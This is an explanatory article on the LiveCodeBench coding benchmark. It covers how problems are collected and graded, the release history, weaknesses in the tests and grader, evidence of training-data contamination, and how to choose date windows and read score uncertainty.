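# The LiveCodeBench coding benchmark and leaderboard

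## What LiveCodeBench is, why it was made and who maintains it

LiveCodeBench is a benchmark that measures how well large language models write computer programs. Its problems come from contests on three websites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem is labelled with its contest date, so testers can choose problems that appeared after a model's training ended, which should not be in its training data. Researchers at UC Berkeley, MIT and Cornell introduced the benchmark in March 2024, and AI companies and independent testers have since used it to compare models. A LiveCodeBench score nearly always refers to one task, writing a program from a problem description. The benchmark also has tasks in repairing programs, predicting what a program will output, and predicting the correct output for a given input from the problem description.

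### The terms behind a score

A model's training cutoff is the date after which, according to its developer, nothing was added to its training data. Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in that data. A contaminated model can score well by recall, which makes its score a poor measure of how it would do on a new problem. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) illustrates such recall with an experiment in which researchers showed four public models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and let the models continue the text. Some of the models wrote out further test items, including the questions, options and answers, that were not in the text they had been shown.

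LiveCodeBench marks a program by running it on hidden tests, which are inputs with known correct outputs. The model sees only the few example inputs and outputs in the problem description. If the program fails even one hidden test, the attempt counts as a failure.

The published figure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that pass every test, averaged over problems. Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, had each model answer each problem ten times. If 7 of a model's 10 answers to a problem pass, that problem scores 0.7. If all 10 pass on a second problem and only 1 passes on a third, the model's pass@1 over the three is (0.7 + 1.0 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6, or 60%. Hugging Face's *Introducing the LiveCodeBench Leaderboard* (2024) gives a shorter formula, total correct answers divided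 by total attempts, which produces the same result (here 18 out of 30) if every problem gets the same number of attempts. A score of 60% can therefore include problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others, like the first and third here.

### What was wrong with HumanEval

Before LiveCodeBench, the usual benchmark was HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises that OpenAI published in 2021. The exercises never change and anyone can download them, so they are convenient to use but very likely to end up in training data. In his doctoral dissertation, *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, Jain (2026) recalls that by 2023 some models were improving much faster on HumanEval than on code they had not seen. Developers could try to remove the test problems from their training data by searching for matching text, but this misses reworded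 copies.

HumanEval also had too few tests. When a later version, HumanEval+, added more tests to the same problems, some models' scores fell by up to 8%. HumanEval was also approaching saturation, where leading models score so high and so close together that a benchmark no longer separates them. It has 164 problems, each worth about 0.6 of a percentage point, so a narrow lead near the top can depend on two or three problems. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, considers HumanEval saturated, and HumanEval+ near its ceiling and probably contaminated. Harder collections of contest problems, including APPS and CodeContests, existed in 2023, but Jain faults them for weak tests and ambiguous wording. They were also fixed sets, so their problems leaked into training data too.

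In 2024 Jain and colleagues tested whether models that did well on HumanEval also did well on other problems. They compared models' pass@1 on HumanEval+ with their pass@1 on LiveCodeBench's easy problems from September 2023 onwards. The correlation was 0.72, so HumanEval+ scores accounted for only about half (0.72² ≈ 0.52) of the variation in the easy-problem scores, although both tests are supposed to measure the same skill.

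The models that did well on HumanEval+ but badly on LiveCodeBench were mostly open models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on selected examples. Closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, scored about the same on both tests. So did base models, which have had only the first, broad stage of training. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-Instruct 1.3B, a very small model that scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. On HumanEval+ it ranked above Command R+, a model nearly a hundred times its size. The larger DeepSeek-Instruct 33B trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ but by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench's code generation task.

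If LiveCodeBench's easy problems were simply harder than HumanEval's, the scores of base models and closed models should have dropped too, but they mostly didn't, so the fine-tuning looks like the cause. Jain and colleagues call this potential overfitting, and their caution seems right because there are two possible explanations. The fine-tuning data may have contained the HumanEval exercises themselves, which would be contamination, or many exercises of the same type, which would raise the HumanEval score without contamination. Either way, a buyer who chose a model on its HumanEval score in 2024 could have chosen badly. These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, so they explain why people wanted a new benchmark but don't show how today's models rank.

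### Releases and the newest problems

The project's code repository dates from 12 March 2024. LiveCodeBench's website still describes the first problem set, which had just over 300 problems, and lists 29 models. On 16 April 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced a public leaderboard. By the June revision of the paper, the set had 511 problems and the authors had tested 52 models. After peer review, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, published the paper in 2025. That version covers 612 problems.

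The team issues the problems in dated releases, each containing everything in the one before. *livecodebench*, NVIDIA's documentation for its own packaged version of the benchmark, lists six releases. The last column below shows the difference between one release and the next.

| Release | Dates of problems | Problems | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| release_v1 | May 2023 to March 2024 | 400 | – |
| release_v2 | May 2023 to May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
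| release_v3 | May 2023 to July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| release_v4 | May 2023 to September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| release_v5 | May 2023 to January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| release_v6 | May 2023 to April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

Researchers use "v6" for two different sets of LiveCodeBench problems. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses it for all 1,055 problems, while *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) uses it for only the 175 problems from January to April 2025. The confusion probably comes from the project's own software. The instructions reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *LiveCodeBench* list short labels such as "v1" and "v4_v5" alongside the full release names, apparently for selecting slices of the set.

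The two sets differ in difficulty as well as size. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) lists 43 easy, 52 medium and 80 hard problems among the 175 newest, so 46% are hard, compared with 24% (123 of 511) in release_v2. A model would probably score lower on the 175 than on the full set, so a "v6" score is hard to interpret without a problem count.

As of December 2026, release_v6 is the newest known release, and its last problems date from April 2025. The evidence is indirect but fairly consistent. NVIDIA's documentation for software version 26.03, presumably from March 2026, lists no later release. Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, calls v6 the newest version on its results page, *LiveCodeBench* (2026), last updated on 1 September 2026. It has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026),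 from August, relies on dated problems and also stops at April 2025. The November paper on planning and coding used LiveCodeBench partly because recent problems carry less risk of contamination, but the newest problems it used were already about 19 months old.

All of these people could have missed a quiet release, but that is not very likely. The end dates in the table are two to four months apart up to release_v6, and about twenty months have passed since the last one. The public set therefore has no unseen problems for any model with a training cutoff after release_v6's end date.

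### Authors, funding and upkeep

The paper has ten authors. Six were at Berkeley: Naman Jain, King Han, Fanjia Yan, Tianjun Zhang, Koushik Sen and Ion Stoica. Alex Gu and Armando Solar-Lezama were at MIT, and Wen-Ding Li was at Cornell. The paper lists no university for the tenth, Sida I. Wang. Jain, the first author, was Sen's doctoral student and mentored Han and Yan, who were undergraduates. In the conference version of *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) thank Nikhil Thakur for helping to maintain the benchmark.

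The US National Science Foundation and the industrial sponsors of Berkeley's SKY Lab funded LiveCodeBench. Those sponsors included Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Samsung SDS, Uber and VMware, so Google helped pay for a benchmark that ranks its own Gemini models. Such funding is common in academic computer science, and the paper includes the usual statement that its conclusions are not necessarily those of the sponsors.

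Gathering new problems is mostly automated, but each update still needs people to adjust the difficulty limits and improve the filters that remove unsuitable problems.

Outsiders can submit results for the leaderboard. At first they ran the project's software on their own model, then filled in a form and attached the model's answers and pass@1 scores. By early 2025, according to the instructions that Ecosyste.ms reproduces, they instead had to propose an addition to a public repository of submissions, and the team accepted results only for code generation. Under both systems the team reviewed each submission before adding the model. Because submissions include the model's answers, a reviewer can check the scores by rerunning the tests, though it is unclear how often anyone did so. The team also keeps a public list of errors in the benchmark, covering faulty tests and problems that a program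 cannot grade fairly.

Maintenance of LiveCodeBench appears to have slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / LiveCodeBench / LiveCodeBench issue stats*, from around September 2025, shows two maintainers and lists neither as active. It counts 75 issues and 35 pull requests over the project's life, and the most common issue label was a request to add a model. The team had merged 15 of the pull requests, nine of them in the previous year, so the repository was still receiving changes.

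The file history of LiveCodeBench's leaderboard page on Hugging Face shows only seven changes, from April 2024 to around May 2024. At some point, probably in late 2024, LiveCodeBench's account page showed a "Configuration error" beside the leaderboard. It is uncertain whether the leaderboard still loads in December 2026. The dataset has a longer history, since it must have changed at least once after the last contests of April 2025 for release_v6 to exist.

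Jain has moved on to other work. AI Engineer's conference speaker profile, *Naman Jain*, lists him in 2025 at Cursor, the company behind an AI code editor, where he works on a benchmark called CursorBench. The last LiveCodeBench problems date from the same year, but any connection to his move is a guess. He finished his dissertation in May 2026, and its second chapter is about LiveCodeBench. That chapter's introduction keeps the figures from early 2024 (400 problems, 29 models), and the dissertation's opening chapter describes the tests as "refreshed weekly from competition platforms". *USA* likewise called the benchmark "continuously updated" in September 2026. Both phrases accurately describe the original design, but they have been out of date for the public problem set since April 2025.

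## How problems are collected and answers are graded

### From contest page to problem set

Jain and colleagues wrote a scraper for each of the three contest sites. These programs read the sites' public pages and save each problem's description, contest date and difficulty rating, along with any tests and correct solutions they can find.

Filters then remove problems that don't suit automatic grading. LiveCodeBench stores one expected output for each test input and checks whether a program's output matches it exactly. This doesn't work for interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the contest's judging software while it runs, and it can reject correct programs when a problem has several correct answers. The team removed both kinds, as well as problems with images and problems that ask for a data structure. The filters find interactive and multiple-answer problems by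 searching the description for keywords, so they miss some. Filtering still helps, since about a quarter of the problems in CodeContests, one of the older collections, accept more than one output for the same input.

The team also set a difficulty limit for each site, because a problem that every model fails cannot separate good models from bad ones. At the time, GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. The table lists the limits and, in brackets, the number of problems at each level in the 511-problem release_v2.

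| Site | Contests included | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Average tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | Beginner contests | Rated under 200 (99) | 200 to under 400 (91) | 400 to 500 (77) | 267 | 15.6 |
| LeetCode | Weekly and biweekly contests | LeetCode's own label (79) | LeetCode's own label (113) | LeetCode's own label (43) | 235 | 19.0 |
| Codeforces | Divisions 3 and 4, the easiest | Rated 800 (4) | Over 800, up to 1000 (2) | Over 1000, up to 1300 (3) | 9 | 11.1 |

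AtCoder and LeetCode supplied 502 of the 511 problems. Codeforces supplied only nine because even its easiest divisions had harder problems than the other sites, and because it cuts off long tests when displaying them. A LiveCodeBench score is therefore almost no evidence of how a model would do on Codeforces, although descriptions of the benchmark usually list all three sites.

LiveCodeBench later included problems from AtCoder's Regular Contests, a harder series that the team had at first deliberately avoided. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 101 AtCoder problems from release_v6, some of which came from these contests. Their inclusion probably helps explain why hard problems make up a much larger share of the newest 175 problems than of the earlier releases.

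### Where the tests come from

For years AtCoder published its hidden tests after each contest, and LiveCodeBench uses those directly. LeetCode keeps its tests private, so Jain and colleagues made their own. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write small programs that generate test inputs. Each problem has two programs that generate random inputs and four that generate adversarial inputs, chosen to trigger common errors.

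The example random generator in the team's prompts makes lists of up to 10, 1,000 and 100,000 numbers. The example adversarial generators make lists in which all the numbers are equal, or in which small and large numbers alternate. The very long lists are meant to catch programs that give the right answer but take far too long.

The expected outputs, which a model's program must match, come from running correct human-written solutions that the team collected, not from a language model. The team also used these solutions to check that the generated inputs were usable. For some of the more recent LeetCode problems, the team added inputs on which LeetCode's judge had failed a submitted program. For the nine Codeforces problems, people helped build the input generators.

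*Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), a version of the benchmark for twelve programming languages, describes the hidden tests as the official ones from the contests. That is wrong for LeetCode problems, which use generated tests. The AtCoder problems from January to April 2025 probably use generated tests too, because, according to Ma and colleagues, AtCoder stopped publishing tests for new contests in December 2024. Testers now use these AtCoder problems most because they are the newest.

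### One problem in four scenarios

Jain and colleagues illustrate the benchmark's four tasks, which they call scenarios, with a single LeetCode problem. Given a list of positive integers, a program must return the total number of times the most frequent elements occur. In the list [1, 3, 3, 4, 4], 3 and 4 each occur twice, so the answer is 2 + 2 = 4.

In code generation, the model writes a program from the problem description. The sample program in the illustration counts how many numbers share the highest frequency but doesn't multiply that count by the frequency, so its approach would give 2 instead of 4.

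In self-repair, the model gets its failed program back with the error message or the test it failed, and has one chance to fix it. In this example, the fix is to multiply the count by the frequency. A problem counts as solved if either the first program or the repaired one passes, so self-repair scores are normally higher than code generation scores.

In code execution, the model receives a correct program written by a person, along with an input, and must predict what the program will return. For example, it must predict 4 for the input [1, 3, 3, 4, 4]. In test output prediction, the model receives the same input but sees the problem description instead of the program, and must work out from it that a correct program would return 4.

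| Scenario | Size of the set | GPT-4o's score in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 511 problems | 41.9% |
| Self-repair | Same problems | 49.1% |
| Code execution | 479 items from 85 problems | 39.1%, or 91.0% when told to reason step by step |
| Test output prediction | 442 items from 181 problems | 68.9% |

These scores don't show which scenario is hardest in general, because the problem sets differ. For code execution, the team kept only short programs with simple arithmetic that finish in roughly 1,000 steps. Models that did well in one scenario mostly did well in the others, so the three extra scenarios changed the rankings only a little. The correlation between every pair of scenarios was above 0.88. However, Claude 3 Opus trailed GPT-4 Turbo at writing programs but beat one version of it at test output prediction.

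Code generation is the only one of the four tasks still active on the public benchmark. Ivanova and colleagues note that the two latest releases, v5 and v6, cover only code generation, and the leaderboard had already stopped taking submissions for the other three tasks. Anyone can still run some of those tasks privately. For example, NVIDIA's documentation says its software supports code execution.

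### Run settings and pass@5

In the original set-up, each model writes ten answers to each problem in Python, at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word or word fragment is, and 0.2 is low. A top-p of 0.95 limits the choice to the most likely options that together make up 95% of the probability. All models get much the same prompt, and those trained to follow instructions get no worked examples.

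The temperature matters more for some models than for others. Ivanova and colleagues ran 24 models at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on the same problems, all from February 2025 onwards. In Python, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about 74% at all three settings, but DeepSeek-R1-0528 fell from 66.3% at 0.2 to 59.8% at 1.0.

LiveCodeBench's software calculates pass@5 as well as pass@1. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one of five answers to a problem passes every test. If a model has given n answers and c of them pass, the general formula for k answers is

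pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 answers pass. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them contain only wrong answers. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92, while pass@1 for the same ten answers is 0.30.

A score needs to be labeled pass@1 or pass@5 because the two can differ widely, as 0.30 and 0.92 do here. Pass@5 is a fair measure for someone who can test five programs and keep one that works, but it greatly overstates how well the model will do for someone who uses the first program it writes.

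Each test also has a time limit. Ivanova and colleagues used six seconds, the default in EvalScope's *live code bench*, a third-party version of the benchmark. A correct program can run out of time and fail on a slow or overloaded computer. According to LiveCodeBench's instructions, this changes scores by less than 0.3 points. The instructions recommend raising the limit or grading fewer programs at once if scores vary more than that.

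### Wrong programs that pass

A program that passes every hidden test can still be wrong, because the tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. HumanEval had this problem, and so does LiveCodeBench, though people disagree about how serious it is in LiveCodeBench.

To find out how many tests would be enough, Jain and colleagues graded the same models' programs with anywhere from 0 to 100 hidden tests. Pass@1 fell steeply at first as wrong programs failed the added tests, then levelled off at about 20 tests. Since more tests make grading slower, they kept fewer than 25 generated inputs per problem.

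However, the curve would also level off if the extra tests kept catching the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues make this argument with a formula from survey statistics. If the results of n tests have an average correlation of ρ, the tests are equivalent to only about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, if each test has a 30% chance of catching a wrong program and ρ is 0.2, then 20 tests are equivalent to 4.2 independent tests and catch the program about 77% of the time. A hundred tests are equivalent to 4.8 and catch it 82% of the time, and adding more tests of the same kind never raises this above 83%. Scores would barely change after 20 tests, even though about one wrong program in six would still pass however many more the team added.

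Those figures are only an illustration, but actual measurements look similar. Ma and colleagues ran 100 randomly generated tests per problem on wrong programs that people had submitted to contests. The tests caught 82.85% of the programs, but they caught every known wrong program for only 21.89% of the problems. *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, found that every model, including strong ones such as o4-mini, scored lower as more of its tests were used.

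Ma and colleagues checked LiveCodeBench's own tests in two ways. First, they submitted model-written programs that had passed its hidden tests to LeetCode, whose judge rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% for hard ones. Second, they wrote stronger tests for the 101 AtCoder problems mentioned above, guided by people's correct and incorrect submissions. With 40 tests per problem, LiveCodeBench's tests caught 78.85% of people's wrong programs and the new tests caught 93.44%. With the new tests, models' average pass@1 fell by a relative 9.56%, which would lower a score of 60% to about 54%. Two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, swapped places in the ranking.

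The LeetCode result is the more worrying of the two because it concerns programs that models wrote, and they were judged by LeetCode itself rather than by tests that Ma and colleagues designed and had reason to favour. The wrong programs behind the 78.85% figure came from people, whose mistakes are more varied than those of models and harder for generated tests to catch, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the programs that pass LiveCodeBench are wrong. The drop in pass@1 is a better guide to the effect on scores, though it may be different for today's much stronger models.

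*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes two programs that passed all of a benchmark's tests for a problem about removing neighbouring pairs of numbers from a list to get the highest score. On a new list of seven numbers, one program answered 159 and the other 167. The second was wrong because it had paired numbers that were not neighbours.

LiveCodeBench's default tests are also a reduced set. To speed up grading, the team removed many tests and released the rest as code_generation_lite, which gives similar scores, according to LiveCodeBench's instructions. The "not_fast" option restores the full set, but probably only for older problems. On LiveCodeBench's Hugging Face page in late 2024, the full set had last changed in June and the reduced set in October, and NVIDIA's documentation describes its "not fast" task as v2. Scores on later releases therefore most likely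 all come from the reduced tests.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), a separate benchmark despite its name, avoids the problem by sending programs to outside judges such as the one run by Codeforces. Its testers therefore depend on those sites, and the paper lists the lack of its own test generator as a limitation.

### Correct programs that fail

The grader rejects correct answers mostly on problems that the filters should have removed. One copy of LiveCodeBench's public errata list includes nine problems with several correct answers, two interactive problems and three problems with faulty tests. One of those tests uses an input that breaks the problem's rules. No model can solve the interactive problems, so they lower every score equally and don't change the ranking. The problems with several correct answers do more harm, because a model passes or fails depending on which correct answer it gives.

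The list names fourteen of the 1,055 problems, but it is incomplete. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, read models' answers to the 100 newest hard problems in release_v6 and found four more that accept several answers. Three ask for any arrangement that reaches the best possible result. The fourth asks for a decimal number, and the contest allowed a small rounding error. By then the official list had grown to eleven multiple-answer problems, none among these 100. When Gao and colleagues graded the four problems by the contests' own rules, models' scores rose by 1 to 3 points.

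They also found a fault in the grading software that lowered some models' scores much more. The grader runs each program inside the grading software and supplies input through an imitation of Python's standard input. In this imitation, `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, a command for reading one line, returned the first line every time, so programs that used it to read several lines got the wrong data and usually failed. Of 5,425 programs from six models, 371 used the command. The grader failed 86% of those, compared with 18% of the rest.

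Whether a model uses that command is a habit unrelated to how well it solves problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never used it and lost no points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra lost 8.4 points when it answered directly, and 12.6 points in a set-up where several copies of the model planned and revised the work. With both corrections, Fable 5's score for direct answers rose from 87.4% to 90.4% and Terra's from 69.8% to 80.8%. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 9.6, so nearly half of Fable 5's apparent lead came from the grading.

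These results cover only hard problems, and the same faults would probably change scores less on the full release. Gao and colleagues also regraded only programs that had failed, so their corrections could raise a score but not lower it. Any wrong programs that had passed the tests still count as correct in their figures.

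## How to choose a time window and what it can show

A time window is the range of contest dates whose problems count toward a score. The most useful window starts just after the model's training cutoff.

### The procedure

1. Find the model's training cutoff in its developer's documentation. If the developer gives none, use the model's release date.
2. Keep only the problems from contests after that date.
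3. Calculate pass@1 on those problems.
4. Calculate pass@1 on the older problems too, and compare the two scores.

One run of the model on the full problem set is enough for both scores. The `compute_scores` script reads the saved results and accepts a start date and an end date, according to the software instructions by Jain and colleagues.

Suppose a model's cutoff is 31 December 2024. The tester runs it on release_v6 and sets the start date to 2025-01-01. This keeps the 175 problems added in release_v6, which date from January to April 2025, plus any from early January that release_v5 already had. The other 880 or so are older. If the model scores 60% on the older problems and 52% on the newer ones, the score to publish is 52%, together with the dates and the number of problems. The 8-point gap may be a sign of contamination, but harder problems or chance could also produce it.

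To compare several models fairly, the window has to start after the latest of their cutoffs. For their main results, Jain and colleagues used the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards. This left out the problems that DeepSeek's models had probably seen, but the window still starts two months before GPT-4o's cutoff and five months before that of Codestral, a coding model from the French company Mistral. GPT-4o scored highest with 41.9%, just ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 41.1%. GPT-4 Turbo's cutoff was in April 2023, so GPT-4o could have seen two months of problems that GPT-4 Turbo could not, which might account for its whole lead.

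### The drops of 2024

The clearest drop was in DeepSeek-Base 33B, an open model with a cutoff around the end of August 2023. It scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% on those from September. The zero is partly due to chance, since a month has only about 20 LeetCode problems. On all problems from September onwards, the model solved 39.4% of the easy ones and 2.3% of the medium ones. In the conference talk *Coding Evals*, Jain (2025) described a DeepSeek model falling from roughly 50% to between 15% and 20%, which is probably a better guide to the size of the drop. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed that models did better on LeetCode contests from July and August 2023, and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

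GPT-4o's scores fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its stated cutoff. Codestral, with a cutoff at the end of January 2024, scored 36.5% on problems up to that month and 28.3% on later ones.

The conference paper also reports a drop for Claude, but dates it to April 2023 in one place and April 2024 in another. April 2023 can't be right, because the benchmark's first problems are from May 2023. The paper's label for the model suggests Claude 3, but Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, so its training data can't extend to April. The model was most likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 training cutoff according to *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*.

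### Contamination or harder problems?

A lower score on new problems does not prove contamination. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) argues that it is hard to tell whether such a drop means the model is weaker than it seemed or the new problems are harder.

The best evidence that harder problems did not cause the 2024 drops comes from models whose scores did not fall. All of LiveCodeBench was new to GPT-4 Turbo, so harder problems should have lowered its scores too, but Jain and colleagues found no drastic change from month to month. The scores that did fall also fell at different times, each close to the model's own cutoff, whereas a general rise in difficulty would have lowered them all at once.

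In his dissertation, Jain adds that DeepSeek's drop appeared in all four scenarios, which he thinks makes harder problems an implausible explanation. This argument is weaker because the scenarios share many problems. When a problem is harder, solving it, repairing a faulty solution and predicting outputs are usually all harder too.

The same models' scores stayed fairly steady on AtCoder problems, except possibly in May and June 2023, so it is unlikely that the models were simply worse at all kinds of recent contest problems. The result is consistent with LeetCode problems and solutions being in the training data, and AtCoder's being mostly absent or less useful to the models. It is also consistent with a change in LeetCode's problems alone, so it should be considered together with the GPT-4 Turbo result. It doesn't show that the training data contained no AtCoder problems, since a model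 may have seen a problem without learning its solution.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* tested the dates more formally in 2026, using published results for individual problems. It measured how far the pass@1 scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each differed from those of newer models with 2025 cutoffs. It then checked whether this gap changed between the 160 days before a given date and the 160 days after it. Harder problems should lower the scores of both older and newer models, so most of their effect on the gap cancels out.

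Relative to the newer models, GPT-4o scored 9.0 points higher before its October 2023 cutoff than after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9.5 points higher before its April 2024 cutoff than after it. When the researchers shuffled the dates, differences that large appeared only about 2% of the time. Neither model showed a statistically significant difference at the other's cutoff or at any of the four other dates tested. This is the strongest evidence that contamination raised LiveCodeBench scores. But the estimates apply only near the cutoff, so subtracting 9 points from GPT-4o's score on the full set would be wrong.

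The same researchers warn against relying on a simple before-and-after comparison. They gave five leading models forecasting questions about events after the models' cutoffs, and four did significantly better on the earlier questions, although none of the answers could have been in their training data. That data has more information about the period just before the cutoff, which helps with forecasting events soon afterwards. This effect probably matters less for programming puzzles, which rarely depend on recent events.

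### What rewording does to the drop

*Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword the 400 problems in release_v1 so that the same programs would still solve them. On the reworded problems, GPT-4o and GPT-4 no longer showed a clear drop in scores after the training cutoff. The GPT-4o result is more informative, because GPT-4's cutoff was before the benchmark's first problem.

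If the newer problems had needed harder algorithms, GPT-4o's scores should still have dropped on them after o4-mini reworded the problems. The result therefore suggests that familiar wording had helped GPT-4o, unless the rewording also changed how hard the problems were to understand.

The lack of a drop also doesn't show that a model is free of contamination. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public. They chose 40 scientific papers from that data and tested the model with two questions about each, a fill-in-the-blank question copied from the abstract and a question that a language model composed from the paper. A method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of the copied questions but only 17.5% of the composed ones.

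*InteractBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, found no sudden drop for six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its check is too coarse to be reassuring because it averages all problems from a given year onwards, which would smooth out a drop lasting a few months. The objection from the OLMo 2 experiment also applies.

### Changes in difficulty and near-duplicates

Harder problems are a stronger explanation for score drops in later releases. Jain said in his talk that the team had raised the difficulty over time so that the benchmark would keep distinguishing between reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Of the newest 175 problems, 46% are hard, compared with 24% of release_v2.

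This change in the mix of difficulties can produce a large drop by itself. A model that solves 90% of easy problems, 60% of medium ones and 20% of hard ones, regardless of their date, would score 61% on release_v2 and 49% on the newest 175 problems, a fall of 12 points without any contamination.

A tester can remove this effect by comparing scores within each difficulty level, or by averaging the easy, medium and hard scores with equal weight. Jain and colleagues appear to have used equal weights for their main results. GPT-4o's 41.9% is the plain average of its 88.3% on easy problems, 33.2% on medium and 4.2% on hard. But the levels may have changed, since the newer hard problems include some from AtCoder's more difficult Regular Contests.

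Adding a second model for which both sets of problems are new is safer. To check the model with the December 2024 cutoff, the tester could add o4-mini, whose cutoff Zhang and colleagues list as June 2024, and compare both models on problems from July to December 2024 and from January to April 2025. If o4-mini's score falls by about as much as the other model's, the newer problems are probably just harder.

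A date filter rules out exact copies of new problems in the training data, but a model can still benefit from having seen an older problem that closely resembles a new one. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched about 250 gigabytes of training data for text that posed the same problems as Codeforces in different words. It found a few such duplicates per problem on average, even for hard problems, though they were sparse and difficult to detect. LiveCodeBench has very few Codeforces problems, so this figure may not apply to it, but contest writers on every site reuse ideas.

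### The cost of a narrow window

A window with few problems gives an imprecise score. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the tester drew a different set of similar problems. For a score p on N problems it is roughly

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / N)

The table uses p = 0.5, where the standard error is largest. The last column shows two standard errors either way, a range that covers the model's true level about 95% of the time.

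| Problems in the window | Number | Standard error | Range around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of release_v6 | 1,055 | 1.5 points | 47% to 53% |
| Added in release_v6 | 175 | 3.8 points | 42% to 58% |
| Two months of LeetCode problems in 2024 | 40 | 7.9 points | 34% to 66% |

Running the model ten times on each problem reduces the effect of variation between attempts, but it can't make up for having few problems. At a score of 90%, the standard error for the 175 problems is still 2.3 points.

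When a tester compares scores from two separate windows, the uncertainty in the gap includes the error in both scores. In the example with the December 2024 cutoff, the standard errors are 1.7 points for the 60% on 880 problems and 3.8 points for the 52% on 175. The standard error of the gap is √(1.7² + 3.8²), or about 4.1 points. The 8-point gap is just under two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it even if the problems were equally hard.

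Codestral's fall of 8.2 points is similarly uncertain. The June 2024 set had 511 problems, and even if half had come from each period, the fall would be only about two standard errors. DeepSeek's fall from roughly 50% to 15–20% is more than three standard errors, even with only 40 problems in each period.

Jain and colleagues estimate a smaller variation, 1 to 2 points for their 349-problem window, by repeatedly drawing 349 problems from the full set. If they drew each sample without repeats, the samples shared most of their problems, which would explain the low figure. The formula's 2.7 points is the better guide to how much a model's score would vary on a fresh set of problems.

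Two models tested on the same set of problems are easier to compare than these errors suggest, because a hard set tends to lower both scores. Still, a lead of one or two points on 175 problems is weak evidence that one model is better.

### When the cutoff is wrong or incomplete

Choosing a time window depends on the model's training cutoff date, which many developers don't publish. The release date is a cautious substitute, since training must end before release. Using it may exclude several months of clean problems, but it shouldn't include contaminated ones unless the developer later updates the model under the same name.

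Published lists of cutoffs also need checking. Jain and colleagues' table gives 1 January 2023 for more than twenty models from several companies, including Mistral Large, which came out in February 2024. The date looks like a placeholder. Their 2024 preprint gives August 2023 as the cutoff for the Claude 3 models, but the conference version gives April 2023. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* reports finding only a year, 2026, for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

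A correct cutoff date may still cover only the first stage of training. Newer problems can enter later through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which training favours the model's successful attempts at tasks. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* has to assume that the documented cutoffs cover all training data. The model must also have no web search during the test, or it could look up solutions published after its cutoff.

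Sometimes the later training uses LiveCodeBench itself. In April 2025 Agentica and Together AI released DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open model they had trained by reinforcement learning on about 24,000 programming problems. The model card for a smaller version, Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, lists LiveCodeBench among the sources of those problems. The training set includes LiveCodeBench problems from before 31 July 2024, according to Nous Research, which later trained *NousCoder-14B* on the same data.

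The developers of both models tested them on later problems. According to Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the larger DeepCoder scored 60.6% on problems from August 2024 through January 2025, compared with 53% for the model it started from. Nous Research used 454 problems from August 2024 onwards and checked that none of them were in the training set. This is a legitimate way to use a benchmark with dated problems, because the training and test problems don't overlap.

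Testing such a model on the wrong window can inflate its score. About 600 of the 1,055 problems in release_v6 are from before August 2024. A model that had memorised all of those and could solve 60% of the rest would score 83% on the full release. Choosing the window by an earlier model's cutoff doesn't solve this. DeepCoder started from a model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and Zhang and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1's cutoff as October 2023. A window starting in November 2023 would include nine months of problems from the period that DeepCoder's training set covers.

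### Models with cutoffs after April 2025

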